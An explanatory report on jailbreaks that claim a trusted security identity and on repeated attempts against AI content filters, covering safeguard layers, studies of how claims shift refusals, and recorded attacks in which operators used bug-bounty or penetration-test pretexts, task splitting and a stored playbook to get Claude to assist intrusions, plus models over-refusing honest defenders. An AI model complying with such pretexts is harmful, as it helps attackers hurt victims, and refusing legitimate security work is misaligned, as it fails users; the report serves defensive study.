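# Jailbreaks that claim a trusted identity, and why repeated attempts get past AI content filters

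## How an AI service decides whether to answer a request

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks need no technical trick. A person who wants help with an attack claims to be a security engineer, a penetration tester (someone organizations hire to break into their own systems) or a bug-bounty hunter (someone who reports software flaws for a reward). If the model refuses, the person tries again, perhaps with another story. The companies that run large models use several safeguards, and how well repeated attempts work depends a good deal on which safeguards keep a record of earlier attempts.

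Most of these safeguards protect hosted models, which run on a company's computers. Users access these models through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send requests. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home encounters few safeguards beyond the refusals its developer trained into it.

### A harmless question with two uses

Suppose a user asks how a particular piece of malware, or malicious software, stays on a machine after a restart, which security analysts call persistence. A technician cleaning an infected laptop needs the answer to remove the program for good, but someone writing malware could copy the method. This is a dual-use request, meaning the answer can help both defenders and attackers, so the service cannot tell from the text alone whether the request is harmful.

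In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a list of what the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5 should and should not block, and the malware question could fall under more than one of its categories. Malware reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works, is listed as benign. Developing malware is prohibited. Persistence is listed as "high-risk dual use", along with penetration testing and bug bounties, and Anthropic expected to block these activities until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust. The company wrote that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. In a chat message, the service has only the user's word for both. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept its blocks on risky dual-use exchanges but began to allow some searching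 for software vulnerabilities.

That assertion is a claimed identity, meaning a user's unverified statement of who they are or what they are allowed to do. For example, the user with the malware question might add that they work on a hospital's incident-response team. If the user tells the model to answer as a veteran malware analyst, that is an assigned role, meaning a character or job that the user gives to the model. A claimed identity may well be true, while an assigned role is an instruction and so cannot be true or false. One message can contain both. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that stated intent is an unreliable basis for refusal, because malicious users can hide their purpose, and that a policy should weigh the technical content of the request.

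In this report, an attempt is one try at a goal the model has refused, however the request is worded. A session is one continuous conversation or one continuous run of an agent, which is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

### From the account to the log

A request passes through roughly six layers. Services differ in the details, and some merge two layers into one.

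| Layer | What it works from | Record of earlier requests | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Customer details, approvals, past warnings | Yes, while the provider keeps it | Grant, narrow or withdraw access |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | None | Steer the model, but not block |
| Input classifier | The new message, often with the conversation so far | Current session at most | Block, or send on for a closer check |
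| Trained refusal | System prompt and conversation so far | Current session | Answer, answer in part, or decline |
| Output classifier | The reply as it forms, often with the conversation | Current session at most | Cut the reply off |
| Later review | Stored logs, often from many sessions | Yes | Restrict, suspend or ban |

The account that sends a request can affect the decision even before the model reads the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the model is stricter with accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk and refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally help with. An API customer's account may carry requests from thousands of people, so OpenAI's developer documentation page *Cybersecurity checks* asks customers to attach a separate identifier for each end user. Without these identifiers,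 suspicious activity by one person can cause the whole organization to lose access temporarily.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, for instance to tell the model that it works on a bank's help desk. The user's message follows in the same text. Most models keep nothing from one request to the next, so the service resends the conversation so far with each request. Within a session, the model can therefore read its own earlier refusals. A new session starts with only the system prompt, unless the product adds stored notes about the user.

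A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts text into categories. OpenAI runs two tiers of classifiers. A fast one determines whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything high-risk. In an October 2025 technical report, OpenAI wrote that its reasoner takes too much time and computing to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to select what the reasoner assesses. The reasoner sometimes runs asynchronously, so a user may already be reading the answer while it is being checked.

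The model itself is the next layer after the input classifier, and its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. A persuasive story acts most directly on this layer because the model processes the story along with the question. OpenAI tested this layer alone, with its production filters switched off, on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because OpenAI had its attack programs write the prompts to beat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so the improvement probably isn't just the result of memorized defenses.

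Output classifiers catch replies that the model should have declined to give. Anthropic used to check prompts and replies separately, but testers found replies that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, an "exchange classifier" that scores the prompt, then scores the reply in small batches as the model produces it, using the whole conversation as context each time. A single flag stops all further output. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because testers found only two weaknesses in the new system.

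OpenAI has a comparable system for higher-risk uses that monitors the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to resume or block it.

A blocked request can still get a response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

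Later review is slower but can be much more thorough. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan paired real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for successful and failed jailbreaks. OpenAI lists repeat behavior as a factor in its enforcement. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and in some cases a human one, with consequences ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. These reviews require stored logs. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their traffic, so OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for them.

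### Scores and thresholds

A classifier gives each request a score, and the service blocks requests that score above a threshold the operator has chosen. If the technician's malware question scores 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a disguised request for attack code scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 lets both through, and the second is a missed attack. A threshold of 0.3 blocks both, and blocking the technician is a false positive, meaning a legitimate request, session or user that a safeguard flags or blocks. A threshold of 0.42 would handle both correctly, but the operator cannot know that in advance, and across millions of requests the scores of honest and dishonest users overlap.

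Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin". It made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier releases. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

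The number of attacks a filter catches means little without its false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack. In their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then count the attacks that succeed.

Using two checks in sequence eases this tradeoff. In Anthropic's production design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds them up. It takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. A running average over successive pieces of text keeps one odd word from triggering the probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a full classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the two,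 with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe can be highly sensitive because passing its threshold leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests for a second check, and the full system refused 0.05%. The first generation of the system would have refused 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, treats the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, which is fair if nearly all the traffic is harmless. These classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Security requests are harder to classify because so much legitimate security work looks like an attack.

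In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported its monitor's recall (the share of dangerous cases it catches) on a deliberately difficult test set. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the monitor missed about one in five of the hard cybersecurity cases. It caught 74.9% on prompts alone and 79.8% on replies alone. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases than this test set, but a determined attacker will look for them.

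### Why the same prompt can get different replies

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the service normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. An early pick can steer the reply toward a refusal or an answer, because the model continues from the tokens already written.

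*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, expresses this as a formula. The model V draws its reply r from a distribution that depends on the query q and the history H, which begins with the system prompt: r ~ V(· | q, H). On this view, the model refuses the malware question with some probability, perhaps 99% or perhaps 60%, and one refusal is not enough to tell which.

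A classifier generally gives the same text the same score, so an input classifier that blocked a message will block an identical copy. An output classifier, however, has new text to score each time the model writes a new reply. OpenAI's tests against adaptive attackers account for both chance and persistence. If an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

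### Three things people call "trying again"

A user may resend a refused request word for word. Only the random sampling of the response changes, so this works only if the first refusal was partly due to chance. Any system that keeps the last few messages can easily detect the repetition by comparing them, but a per-request filter, which judges each request or reply on its own, has no earlier messages to compare.

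More often people change the request after a refusal by rewording it, asking for less, or adding a claimed identity. Every layer then has new text to judge, and the user has learned something from the last answer. In June 2026 the security trade publication *SC Media* reported on Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5, in which the safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. When an automated attacker had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation after each block, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Rewinding helps the attacker because it deletes the refusal from the history that the model reads next. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic work.

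The third practice is to spread the attempts over several sessions or accounts. Each new session may repeat the whole request or contain one harmless-looking piece of a larger job, a method called task splitting. Li and colleagues distinguish defenders by how much they can observe, whether a single turn, a full session, or several sessions together. A defender can see the purpose of an attack divided among separate sessions only by linking them, which requires shared information such as an account or a user identifier. In its monitoring of agents that exceed their instructions, OpenAI reports that some API requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each request, but it cannot join them into a sequence or pause the conversation they belong to.

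## How a claimed identity changes a model's answer

Suppose two people ask how a piece of malware survives a restart, and one of them adds, "I am a security engineer." That sentence can change the reply, because the request is dual-use and the model has to infer its purpose from the other text it has. In a new session, that text may be only what the user has written about themselves. Linder and colleagues show two requests for the same actions, one that a model refused and one that it answered.

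The model cannot check the claim, so it can only judge whether the claim is plausible and fits the rest of the conversation. If someone claims to defend a hospital network and then asks how to avoid setting off the hospital's alarms, the mismatch gives the model reason to doubt them, but a careful liar avoids such mismatches. Some models make up their own identity tests, but the user's answers are also unverified text.

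### What people claim to be

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, catalog the ways attackers construct prompt injections, which are inputs that override the instructions of the application around a model. The catalog leaves out jailbreaks aimed only at a model's safety training, but claims of authority look much the same in both. One of its 34 techniques is the authority claim, which has seven forms:

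- posing as an insider, such as an administrator or the model's provider
- citing professional credentials
- announcing an official policy
- impersonating the person who set the task
- imitating an authoritative document
- asserting that someone has already consented
- citing an endorsement from a third party

In a related technique, the pretext, the user gives a purpose such as research or security testing instead of an identity. People's claims about security work fit these categories only roughly.

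| Claim | What it would establish if true | What it would leave open | Nearest form in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | The user has a lawful use for such knowledge | Whether anyone authorized work on this target | Professional credentials |
| Ownership of the target | The user may test or repair that system | Whether the user will apply the answer to some other system | None of its own; closest to consent |
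| Contest or bug bounty | An organizer has invited attacks | Which systems and methods the rules allow | Security-testing pretext |
| Permission already given | Someone agreed to the work | Who agreed, and whether they had the right to | Consent or endorsement |
| Developer or administrator | The user controls the model or the service | Why the instruction arrives as an ordinary user message | Insider identity |

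Security specialists distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which establishes what that person may do. A claimed profession concerns only authentication, so even a true claim can leave open whether the person is authorized. For example, a penetration tester with no contract for a particular network has no more right to break into it than anyone else.

Claims to be the model's developer are unusual because where they appear can be some evidence against them. AI companies rank instructions by the channel they arrive on, with the system prompt above the user's message. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of OpenAI's published rules, text in a lower channel should not override a higher one by default, however authoritative it sounds. A real developer could put the instruction in the system prompt instead of a user's message. A real security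 engineer using an ordinary chat app can't do that and must type the same sentence an impostor would.

The catalog puts assigned roles in a separate class because they change the situation the model is acting in rather than its reasons to comply. It also separates claims made in plain prose from forged system messages. Software can help expose a forged message by marking where each real message begins and ends, but no formatting rule can show that a job title is false, so the catalog recommends verifying authority outside the prompt.

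Attackers evidently think claiming a trusted identity is worth trying. Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering, which includes claims of authority, in 29% of 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and in 67% of a sample of 4,000 from a contest where people could adapt to live defenses. Social engineering also covers urgency, flattery and other pressure, so these figures don't isolate identity claims. They also don't measure success. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that contest and one other achieved their goal.

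### What a free claim is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a claim should affect suspicion. The figures that follow are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. Imagine 1,000 people who ask the same dual-use question, of whom 50 (5%) are malicious. If 60% of the malicious askers claim some authority, that makes 30 people. If 30% of the 950 legitimate askers do so, that makes 285. The claim therefore comes from 315 people, 30 of them malicious:

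P(malicious | claim) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.030 / 0.315 ≈ 9.5%

The claim nearly doubles the probability that a person is malicious, from 5% to about 9.5%, though nine in ten people who make it are honest. Among people who don't make the claim, the probability is 20 in 685, or about 2.9%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two claim rates. In the example, malicious askers make the claim twice as often as legitimate ones, so the claim doubles the odds of malice from 1:19 to 2:19. If both groups made the claim equally often, it would not change the odds. If 60% of legitimate askers and 30% of malicious ones made it, the claim would lower the probability of malice from 5% to about 2.6%.

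A rise in the probability of malice from 5% to 9.5% should change the answer only if helping a malicious user would do enough harm. Suppose a service counts helping a legitimate user as a gain of 1 and helping a malicious user as a loss of 15. Answering breaks even when the probability of malice is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so the service should answer at 5% and refuse at 9.5%. If the loss were only 5, the break-even point would be about 16.7%, and the service should answer in both cases.

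The starting figure also matters. Linder and colleagues propose judging a security request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how technically complex it is, and how often legitimate users would be expected to ask for it. If legitimate users rarely need something, a larger share of the people asking for it are likely to be malicious. With a starting figure of 40% and the same claim rates, the claim would raise the probability of malice to about 57%.

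The claim rates are also unlikely to stay fixed, because making the claim takes almost no effort. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If people learn that a certain sentence gets answers, malicious users will add it, as attackers did in recovered logs. If all 50 malicious askers in the example made the claim and legitimate users did not change, the probability of malice after a claim would rise to about 15%. A model that then treated the sentence as a warning sign would catch careless attackers until they dropped it, but it would also treat honest users who kept describing their jobs as suspicious.

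A claim that anyone can make should still count as evidence of good intent when honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. This can happen when the context comes up naturally in honest work and attackers would gain little by inventing it. For example, most people who say they are fixing their own laptop probably are. The claim should not count as such evidence when it alone would get the user a seriously harmful answer, because liars then have the most reason to make it.

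A claim also tells the model which answer would help, even if it isn't evidence that the user is honest. If the user with the malware question says they are cleaning an infected machine, the model can explain how to find and remove the program. That answer is right for a user who is telling the truth and gives a malware author relatively little. A practical test of an answer is therefore what someone who had lied could do with it.

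### When the claim brings more refusals

Models respond to a claimed job title according to associations learned in training, not by applying Bayes' rule, so researchers have to measure how a claim changes the answer. Some measurements show claims backfiring on honest users.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false positive. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

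The models refused 21.8% of the requests that contained authorization language and 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues then had a language model reword the refused requests to remove the authorization language while keeping the technical content. For the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may signal to the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that jailbreaks often include false claims of authorization.

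The size of this effect should be treated with caution. The researchers used keyword searches to decide which requests counted as authorized. Their list of terms included "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", but also weaker signals such as "our network" and "competition", which someone might use without asking for special treatment. They also used pattern matching to identify refusals. When three of the researchers labeled 200 replies by hand, they found refusals in 35% of them, compared with 50% for the automatic method.

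The published percentages also imply that only about 5% or 6% of the requests, or roughly 130, contained authorization language, so a fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is a difference of about ten replies. Some of that improvement may be ordinary randomness, because asking again gives the model another chance to answer, and Campbell and colleagues report no run in which they sent the refused requests again unchanged. In the one rewrite they print, the wording of the user's purpose also changed, so the test changed more than the claim.

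The models refused 50.0% of requests that combined authorization language with attack vocabulary, the highest rate of any group, compared with 28.7% of requests with attack vocabulary alone. The 50.0% figure rests on about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One that used only the attack and authorization terms scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to what a request resembled overall, with the authorization language playing a fairly small part.

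Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran a cleaner test by adding a sentence to otherwise identical prompts. They gave four small open models 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful, on subjects such as violence and crime. They asked each model every question with no introduction, with a claim to be a defense lawyer, with a claim to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, and with a known role-play jailbreak. They turned off random sampling, so differences between the answers could not come from random word choice.

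The two legal claims made Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus refuse 2 to 20 times as often. On average, the supreme-court claim caused more refusals than the lawyer claim. In Gemma 4 and Apertus, the legal claims caused more refusals than the jailbreak. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions without any claim, and adding a claim changed that number little.

Kucherenko and colleagues then split 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme-court claim and 69.0% with it. In German, its refusal rate rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Apertus's refusal rate changed most in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way. The dependence on language suggests that the models had learned an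 inconsistent reaction to the claim rather than a general policy towards lawyers. All four models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer and ran without external filters, so the results may not apply to large hosted services.

### When authority brings more answers

Experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggest the opposite. In the preliminary study *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues found that classic persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

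The researchers asked each model how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar one that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times with each model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Average compliance was 35.3% without the principles and 51.3% with them. Every model complied more often under every principle, though 2 of the 21 increases were not statistically significant. Lennart Meincke, the lead researcher, says in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* that basic persuasion is enough to bypass protections.

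For authority alone, compliance rose from 25% to 35%. This is only indirect evidence about claimed identities, because the user did not claim to be anyone. The prompt gave the model the role of a student in a short fictional scene, where either a famous scientist or a stranger asked the question. In a related test, replacing the stranger with a member of the student's family raised compliance from 23% to 45%. A relative with no credentials had a larger effect than a famous scientist, so the asker's expertise probably isn't the whole explanation.

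Meincke and colleagues think the models learned these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and treat insiders more leniently. They also think later training to be agreeable strengthened the responses. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the persuasion, but persuasion could still influence their answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A cue can have a large effect on such borderline requests but much less effect on requests that a model firmly refuses.

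Claims of authority also appeared in attacks found by an automated search. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including email, payment and stock-trading platforms. Their automated tester tried to make AI agents take harmful actions in them, revising each failed attack based on what had gone wrong, for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept attacks that had worked on one agent and replayed them against others.

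In the finance tests, eight of nine agent setups carried out none of the harmful goals when the user stated them plainly, and the ninth carried out 2.5%. With the tester's attacks, success ranged from 4.0% to 51.5%. The tester could draw on more than 200 strategies, and Chen and colleagues report that its finance attacks converged on institutional authority. This suggests that authority was useful, but it is unclear how much of the increase it caused, because the attacks could also tamper with the agent's tools and the information it read, and the researchers did not rerun them with only the authority removed. The attacks were also selected because they succeeded, so they are stronger than a typical user's first attempt.

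### The same claim on newer models

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of dual-use security tasks, offers a more direct test. It took 50 tasks and added one of four realistic introductions to each: a student's lab assignment, a job on a security engineering team, a penetration test for a client, or an effort to measure AI security skills. The study counted the acceptable requests each model answered and the risky ones it refused.

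Three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model, changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered fewer acceptable ones, between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the introduction, compared with 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, between 20.8% and 50.6% depending on the introduction, compared with 54.5% without one.

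In this test, the effect of claiming a security job title depended on the model, though a sample of 50 tasks is too small for precise estimates. The same four introductions led one model to answer fewer requests from honest users and weakened another model's protection against misuse.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the requests each team chose. Campbell and colleagues and Kucherenko and colleagues used only legitimate requests, most of which the models already answered, so refusals had much more room to rise than to fall. Chen and colleagues began with harmful goals that agents almost always refused, so the attack success rate had little room to fall. A model could in principle show both effects, refusing more honest users who make mild requests and complying with more attackers who make harmful ones. *CyberDualEval* could have detected that combination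 because it scored both kinds of request, but it found the two errors in different models.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of 150 security requests on eight models, separates four outcomes: the model declines, steers the user toward a safer version of the task, gives operational help, or never replies because the provider has blocked the request. Counting only refusals would hide the difference between a claimed identity that moves a model from declining to offering a safer alternative and one that gets it to produce working attack instructions.

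A detailed story might also persuade a model when a bare label doesn't. The elaborate attacks that Chen and colleagues collected are consistent with this, as is a case in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. A model refused a request to get around a limit on login attempts, even though the user said they were testing their own system, but complied with the same request after earlier dialogue had established an accepted precedent. Detail may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Changing who asks the question in a one-paragraph scene was enough to raise compliance in the Wharton experiments, and a short introduction was enough to weaken GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacks on agents had also been selected through repeated trial and error, which may explain their success as much as their detail does.

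How a developer trained a particular model seems to matter more than its release date. The competition study used models from 2024, but a later release date does not guarantee that a model takes context into account. Gemma 4, released in 2026, still refused more harmless questions after a legal claim, while the older Qwen 3 barely reacted. Claude Opus 5.5 was more affected by the introductions than Claude Opus 4.8 was.

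The type of task matters too. In the competition study, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more secure) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. A claim may help when it fits the request and arouse suspicion when it doesn't, though the court documents are evidence against this explanation. A scientist asking about chemistry makes sense, while a lawyer's introduction to an unrelated question about violence may look odd. But Llama 3.1 refused far more often after reading a claim to work for a supreme court, even though few claims could fit a supreme-court judgment better.

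Agents differ from chatbots partly because they read emails and files, so an attacker can plant a forged approval there as well as claim permission in a message. The surrounding software also affects whether an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues found that attacks by the user succeeded against GPT-5.2 58.8% of the time in one agent framework and 38.6% in another. In the first framework, the more effective type of attack depended on the model. Attacks by the user succeeded more often than attacks hidden in outside material against GPT-5.2 (58.8% versus 46.7%), but less often against Gemini 3 Pro (47.9% versus 55.7%).

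An agent may also act before it refuses. In the finance tests, 38.1% of the failed attacks on GPT-5.4 still led to harmful actions, such as trades or emails, before the agent stopped, compared with 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A study that counted only final refusals would record these cases as safe. Campbell and colleagues have the opposite worry, that an agent whose instructions describe it as an authorized defender will get more refusals and cannot rephrase its request as a person would. They did not test this because their data came from single messages.

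Unpredictable responses to identity claims hinder honest users more than liars. A real engineer has only one job to describe and may be refused for describing it, whereas an impostor who is refused can drop the job title, choose another, or take the same story to a different model.

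## Recorded attacks that used a security pretext

Between November 2025 and August 2026, AI companies and security firms published records of real attackers who told a model they were doing authorized security work. The most detailed records cover an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected on its own service, a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, and AI chat logs that hackers left exposed online. Unlike the experiments on identity claims, these records cover hours or weeks of activity against live targets, including what attackers did after the first refusal. But nobody repeated the attacks without the claim, so its effect can't be separated from that of other factors.

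### The espionage campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

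People chose the targets. Software the group had built divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so each copy received a task that looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

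That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, and some of that work was poor. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic has published two versions of the pretext. In the full report, the human operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In Anthropic's blog post of the same title, they told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. Checking where customers work could expose the false identity claimed in the first version, but would do nothing about the role assigned to Claude in the second. The operators may have used both, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic quotes none of the conversations.

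Anthropic also doesn't describe any particular refusal. It writes that the operators had to convince a model trained to avoid harmful behavior, which suggests some resistance, but it doesn't say how many attempts they needed. The operators also combined the pretext with task splitting, and either one alone might have been enough for some of the jobs.

The pretext worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but does not identify a specific message that revealed it. At the peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. Anthropic originally reported thousands of requests per second in its blog post and corrected the figure the next day. The company banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers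 for cyberattacks.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Investigators who report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help other defenders look for the same attackers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists their absence as the main gap in Anthropic's evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in the United Kingdom, made the same complaint to CyberScoop and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

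Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, raised the objection most relevant to the pretext, which is that spies should meet the same refusals that honest security workers keep running into. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reprinted a comment in which he refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can."

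One plausible explanation is that an honest tester tends to describe the whole job, while the GTG-1002 operators hid it from the model by dividing it up. Logs that other researchers have since recovered also show models often complying after a thin security story, so this part of Anthropic's account is easier to believe now than it was in 2025. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to assess because it still rests on data that only Anthropic has seen. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. This claim also comes from Anthropic, although this time the company included indicators of compromise for several of the groups.

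### The break-ins at Mexican government agencies

The Mexican case has better public evidence because the attacker's records became public. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, were trying new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible material that included long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the findings on February 25. A second company, Oasis Security, examined files from a server the attacker had controlled and published its analysis in April. Gambit published its technical report on April 10, according to Live Science.

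The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, and told Claude to act as an elite hacker. The first big target was Mexico's federal tax authority, and the attacker described the work as a penetration test.

Claude objected when the attacker, who claimed to be working on a bug bounty, told it to leave no record of its actions. It couldn't check whether the bounty existed, but it replied that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags" and explained that a genuine bug-bounty hunter has to document the work to report it.

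The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which Gambit says got past the safeguards. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker stored the material in the project's standing instructions, which Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Later sessions therefore began with the attacker's rules in place, and the attacker didn't have to repeat the argument.

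Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which Claude refused at first and the attacker kept changing the scenario until it cooperated. Oasis concludes that the fictional identity made the model abandon its safeguards. The sequence doesn't quite support that explanation, because Claude refused after the attacker had already assigned the role. Something later must have contributed, and the stored playbook is the obvious candidate.

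An Anthropic representative told reporters that the attacker had probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude still refused some requests during the campaign. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the attacker rephrased those requests.

SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, lists nine affected organizations. The attacker took 195 million taxpayer records from the tax authority and the records of 17,000 victims of domestic violence from the state government of Jalisco. At Monterrey's water utility, the attacker took some procurement records but failed to move deeper into the network even with the model's help, apparently because the utility had patched and maintained the system more carefully.

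#### Checking the numbers

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is an average of 32 prompts per session and nearly five commands per prompt. Hackread quotes these figures from Gambit's report, and SOCRadar and Check Point Research give the same ones. All three got them from Gambit, so their agreement rules out a copying error but doesn't independently confirm the count.

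Many of the 1,088 prompts must have continued work that Claude had already accepted, so 1,088 is not the number of jailbreak attempts. Readers also can't calculate how often persistence worked, because none of the three summaries gives the number of refusals or retries.

Some details changed between February and April.

| Detail | February 2026 accounts | Gambit's April report, as others summarize it |
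|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A small group, in Gambit's own post | One operator |
| Duration | Roughly a month | Late December to mid-February |
| Prompts | Over 1,000 | 1,088 |
| What took about 40 minutes | Getting from the first refusal past the safeguards | Getting from the first refusal to running code on a government server |
| Civil records taken | 295 | About 220 million |

The February figures for prompts and civil records come from Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), where "295" is probably a mistake for a number in the millions. A more important discrepancy is that the two versions differ on what took 40 minutes. If that time covers both persuading the model and breaking into the server, the persuasion took less than 40 minutes. In either version, the model's first refusals delayed the attacker by well under an hour.

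#### What the parties dispute

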